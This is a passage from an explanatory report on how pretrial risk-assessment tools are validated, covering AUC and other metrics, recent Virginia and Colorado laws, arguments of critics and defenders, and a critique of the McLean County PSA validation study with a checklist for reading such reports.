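The Bureau of Justice Assistance names AUC in its guidance as a measure of ranking ability and pairs it with calibration. It advises agencies to ask how often a tool wrongly rates people as high or low risk, how it performs by race, ethnicity and gender, and how much the results change with a different sample or method. It warns that relying on a single metric may not give a balanced evaluation. The guidance is advisory and sets no minimum AUC.

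In 2025, Virginia passed a law that applies to courts (Virginia General Assembly, 2025). It defines an "artificial intelligence-based tool" as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. The definition includes "decision support systems", so it should cover a pretrial score that a computer calculates. Whether it covers a VPRAI form that an officer adds up by hand may depend on whether "machine-based" modifies "algorithm" as well as "system".

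The Virginia law requires a human to make every decision about pretrial release, sentencing and parole, though judges were already making the release decisions. It leaves a tool's output open to any challenge that existing law permits. But it doesn't require anyone to validate a tool or publish the results, so a defence lawyer who wants to contest a score gains no new right to validation evidence.

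Colorado's new AI law probably doesn't cover criminal-justice risk tools such as the CPAT-R. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The law covers automated tools that materially influence a "consequential decision", which DLA Piper (2026) lists as decisions on education, employment, real estate, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Bail, sentencing and parole are not on the list. The law's duties for users of these tools also apply to people doing business in Colorado, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and that phrase doesn't naturally describe a court.

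| Rule | Does it name AUC? | Who has to publish? | What follows from a poor result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 36 | No | The local agency and the Judicial Council | Nothing specific |
| Bureau of Justice Assistance guidance | Yes, alongside calibration | Nobody | Advice to revise the items or the scoring |
| Virginia's 2025 law | No | Nobody | Any objection the law already allows |

A change in bail law can also make an existing validation less relevant. *New Bail Bond Procedure Could Lower Bond Amount if Passed* (Rushton, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Washington State Supreme Court was considering a rule that would let judges require bail for flight risk only if they found a "high likelihood" that the person would skip court to avoid prosecution. Missing court for lack of transport would no longer count. A tool with a good AUC for missed court dates of every kind would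 not have been tested on how well it predicts who will skip court to avoid prosecution.

### The case for a standard number

Agencies and researchers who rely on AUC have good reasons for wanting one familiar figure. AUC lets them compare the PSA in Kentucky with the PSA in Harris County, even though people fail at different rates and the courts may group scores differently. Because 37 California counties use the same tool or are moving to it, a standard measure could also show where the tool ranks people unusually badly. The selective-labels problem makes these comparisons imperfect, but it would also affect comparisons of error rates.

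A standard metric also limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. Researchers who can pick a cut-off can usually find one that makes a tool look respectable. The AUC removes that choice because it is calculated across all cut-offs.

Publishing only the AUC is a problem, and Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that most of the studies Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported no other performance measure. They object particularly to developers picking the model with the highest AUC before setting the cut-offs, because the choice of model is then settled by the time anyone argues about the cut-offs. They call the AUC "a baseline validation choice that all further contestation must take for granted". If the court cares most about mistakes at one cut-off, the developer may already have rejected the model that performs best there.

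They ask developers to choose measures that suit the decision, examine more than one aspect of performance, and keep monitoring a tool after a court adopts it. For a release decision, that means publishing the errors at the cut-offs the court uses. Three of the five authors worked at the ACLU, including Aaron Horowitz, who had co-written the ACLU of Colorado's letter against the CPAT-R.

Comparing pairs of people works just as well with three categories as with a hundred scores, so they go too far in calling the use of AUC for tools with several risk levels "mathematically incoherent". The AUC's weakness with such tools is that it can't show which boundaries between categories separate people by risk, as with the top three categories of the CPAT-R.

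### Rejecting the tools whatever their AUC

Other critics would rather end the use of these tools than improve the reporting on them. The Pretrial Justice Institute helped create Colorado's CPAT and promoted risk assessment for years, but withdrew its support in 2020 after concluding that tools built on data from an unequal system would reproduce the inequality. The ACLU also opposes using them in release decisions. An AUC of 0.80 for new arrests doesn't address the objection that arrests mainly record where the police patrol, or the objection that a court shouldn't jail one person because of how others behaved.

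Some civil rights groups have instead challenged the rules for using risk tools. California's Judicial Council proposed such rules under SB 10, a law to replace money bail that voters later rejected. Upturn and several other groups replied that the rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible and to protect civil rights. Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* summarises their submission.

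Critics also make the practical complaint that many courts use tools without good evidence of any kind. Mapping Pretrial Injustice cites the Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 survey, in which only 45 percent of jurisdictions had a validation study. The campaigners' own interviews produced validation information for 33 jurisdictions, and most of the studies were not by an independent researcher. The campaigners also quote the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Evan Lowder, who define a valid tool as one that estimates risk at "statistically significant and politically acceptable rates". Desmarais and Lowder concede a good deal to the critics by including political acceptability, because no statistical test can determine it.

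Defenders of the tools reply that the alternative has even less evidence behind it. In April 2026 the Judicial Council of California told the state legislature that, according to research, validated tools can predict risk better than unaided human judgement. In October 2026 the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* recommended that states require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision, revalidate it periodically and never make it the sole basis for detention. It also recommended replacing bail schedules, which set a price for release according to the charge.

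The comparison with bail schedules is a strong one, because a schedule is in effect a score with a single item. A researcher could treat the dollar amounts as scores and calculate their AUC on the same people used to test a risk tool. In Virginia's 1998–99 data, people charged with violence failed less often than people charged with drug offences, so a schedule that asked more of the first group would have put many of those pairs in the wrong order. (It might still make sense as a guard against the most serious crimes.)

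But a weak alternative doesn't make every tool good enough, and R Street's proposal doesn't define "validated." Terranova and Ward accepted any AUC above 0.50, and SB 36 would accept less than that. A state that adopted the recommendation without defining the term could require courts to use a tool that barely works.

### The McLean County report

*Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, by Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020) of Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, is an example of a fuller report. It tested the PSA on 6,345 cases from January 2016 to January 2020 in which the defendant spent at least a day on release. APPR's website files the report under September 2025, but it is dated 9 November 2020 and should not be mistaken for a recent test, especially as Illinois ended money bail in 2023.

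| Outcome | Base rate | AUC | Failure rate at the lowest score | Failure rate at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date that led to a warrant | 18.1% | 0.70 | 9.1% | 51.8% |
| New arrest | 15.5% | 0.67 | 4% | 30% |
| New violent arrest | 5.5% | 0.61 | 4% (no flag) | 13% (flag) |

The last two columns are more useful to a judge than the AUCs. About half of the people with the highest missed-court score missed court, and 87 percent of those with a violence flag were not arrested for a violent offense.

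Greiner and colleagues also tested whether each extra point adds the same amount of risk. On the new-arrest scale, each point adds about 5 percentage points. On the missed-court scale, a point adds from 3.2 to 12.9 percentage points, with the smaller increases mostly at the bottom. An officer who assumes that moving from 1 to 2 on that scale adds as much risk as moving from 4 to 5 would be wrong, and could not learn this from the AUC.

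They then reported the balanced accuracy at every possible cut-off. This is the average of the share of people with a failure who scored above the cut-off and the share of people without one who scored at or below it. The best result for missed court dates was 0.67, when a score of 4 or more counted as a prediction of failure.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show how a tool's mistakes divide between missed failures and false positives. A value of 0.67 could mean that the cut-off catches 60 percent of failures and flags 26 percent of everyone else, or that it catches 45 percent and flags 11 percent. The measure also includes a value judgement. About 4.5 people came to court for each one who didn't, so giving equal weight to the accuracy rates for the two groups treats failing to flag someone who doesn't appear as 4.5 times as bad as flagging someone who does. For violent arrests the ratio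 is 17. Balanced accuracy, which the researchers chose to supplement the AUC, is therefore open to the same objection that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make to the AUC.

A validation report that publishes more metrics can count the same evidence twice. For a yes-or-no flag, for example, balanced accuracy equals AUC, but Greiner and colleagues list them separately, as 0.605 and 0.61. They call the first "moderate" evidence that the violence flag is valid and the second "weak" evidence.

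The results by race are useful but contain mistakes. Black and white defendants with the same new-arrest score did not differ significantly in arrest rates. But at the two lowest missed-court scores, Black defendants missed court 5.2 to 7.2 percentage points more often than white defendants. The AUCs for both scales were significantly higher for white defendants, but the AUCs alone would not have shown which scores had the gap in missed court dates.

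The paper also reports a regression in which each extra missed-court point multiplies a white defendant's odds of missing court by 1.88. For Black defendants, the multiplier is 0.82 times as large, or 1.54. The score therefore separates Black defendants by risk less sharply than white defendants. Over the full scale, the odds rise about 23-fold for white defendants and about 9-fold for Black defendants. The paper misinterprets the 0.82 as lower odds for Black defendants at each score (by 12 percent in one place and 18 percent in another) and calls the effect small.

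Their summary table by race lists 3,036 released Black defendants, while the text gives 2,662. The larger number equals the number of people who were not white, so that row probably includes everyone recorded as neither Black nor white. Even then, the missed-court rates in the Black and white rows average about 17 percent, not the 18.1 percent reported for the whole sample. The rows for men and women are consistent with the whole-sample figures.

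Greiner and colleagues found that a missed court date in the past two years correlated more strongly with missing court than the PSA's whole missed-court score did. This suggests that a rule using only that item might do as well as the score. They didn't calculate an AUC for the item, which would have tested this directly.

They are unusually clear about the limits of validation, writing that it "provides no information on whether a jurisdiction is better or worse off" with a tool. They note that a good tool can appear to perform poorly if judges detain the riskiest people. The county's records would have missed some arrests outside the county, and the state police had not approved a request for statewide data by October 2020.

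### Reading a validation report

The table lists what a reader needs from a report and what can stay hidden without it, using McLean County as the example.

| What to look for | What its absence can conceal | The McLean County report |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome separately, with a definition | Weak prediction of violence or flight, behind a larger number of minor failures | Three separate outcomes. A missed date counts only if it led to a warrant |
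| The sample, including dates, exclusions and time on release | A test on the people who set the weights, or an AUC shaped by whom judges detained | Four years of cases. It leaves out the 19 percent with no full day on release |
| The number of people in each category | A top category too small to judge. Readers also can't recalculate the AUC | No table of people by score |
| The observed failure rate in each category | Categories that differ in name but hardly in risk, as in the CPAT-R | Plotted for every score and for the violence flag |
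| The AUC with its confidence interval | A result that could be due to chance, especially for rare outcomes | Three AUCs, without intervals in the text. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the one for missed court is about 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Calibration, overall and by group | Percentages that are out of date, or a score that means different things for different groups | The PSA's scores have no percentages to check, but the authors compare failure rates by race and gender at each score |
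| False positives and missed failures at the court's own cut-offs, by group | Who bears the mistakes, and how many people a court would detain or supervise for each failure it might prevent | Balanced accuracy at hypothetical cut-offs. The authors did not study the county's release matrix |
| A comparison with a simple rule | A long tool or interview that adds nothing to age and past record | Correlations only, with one item ahead of the full missed-court score |
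| Who did the study and who paid | Choices of outcome, sample or cut-off that favour the tool | A university lab that did not develop the PSA, but had support for other studies from the foundation that funded the tool |
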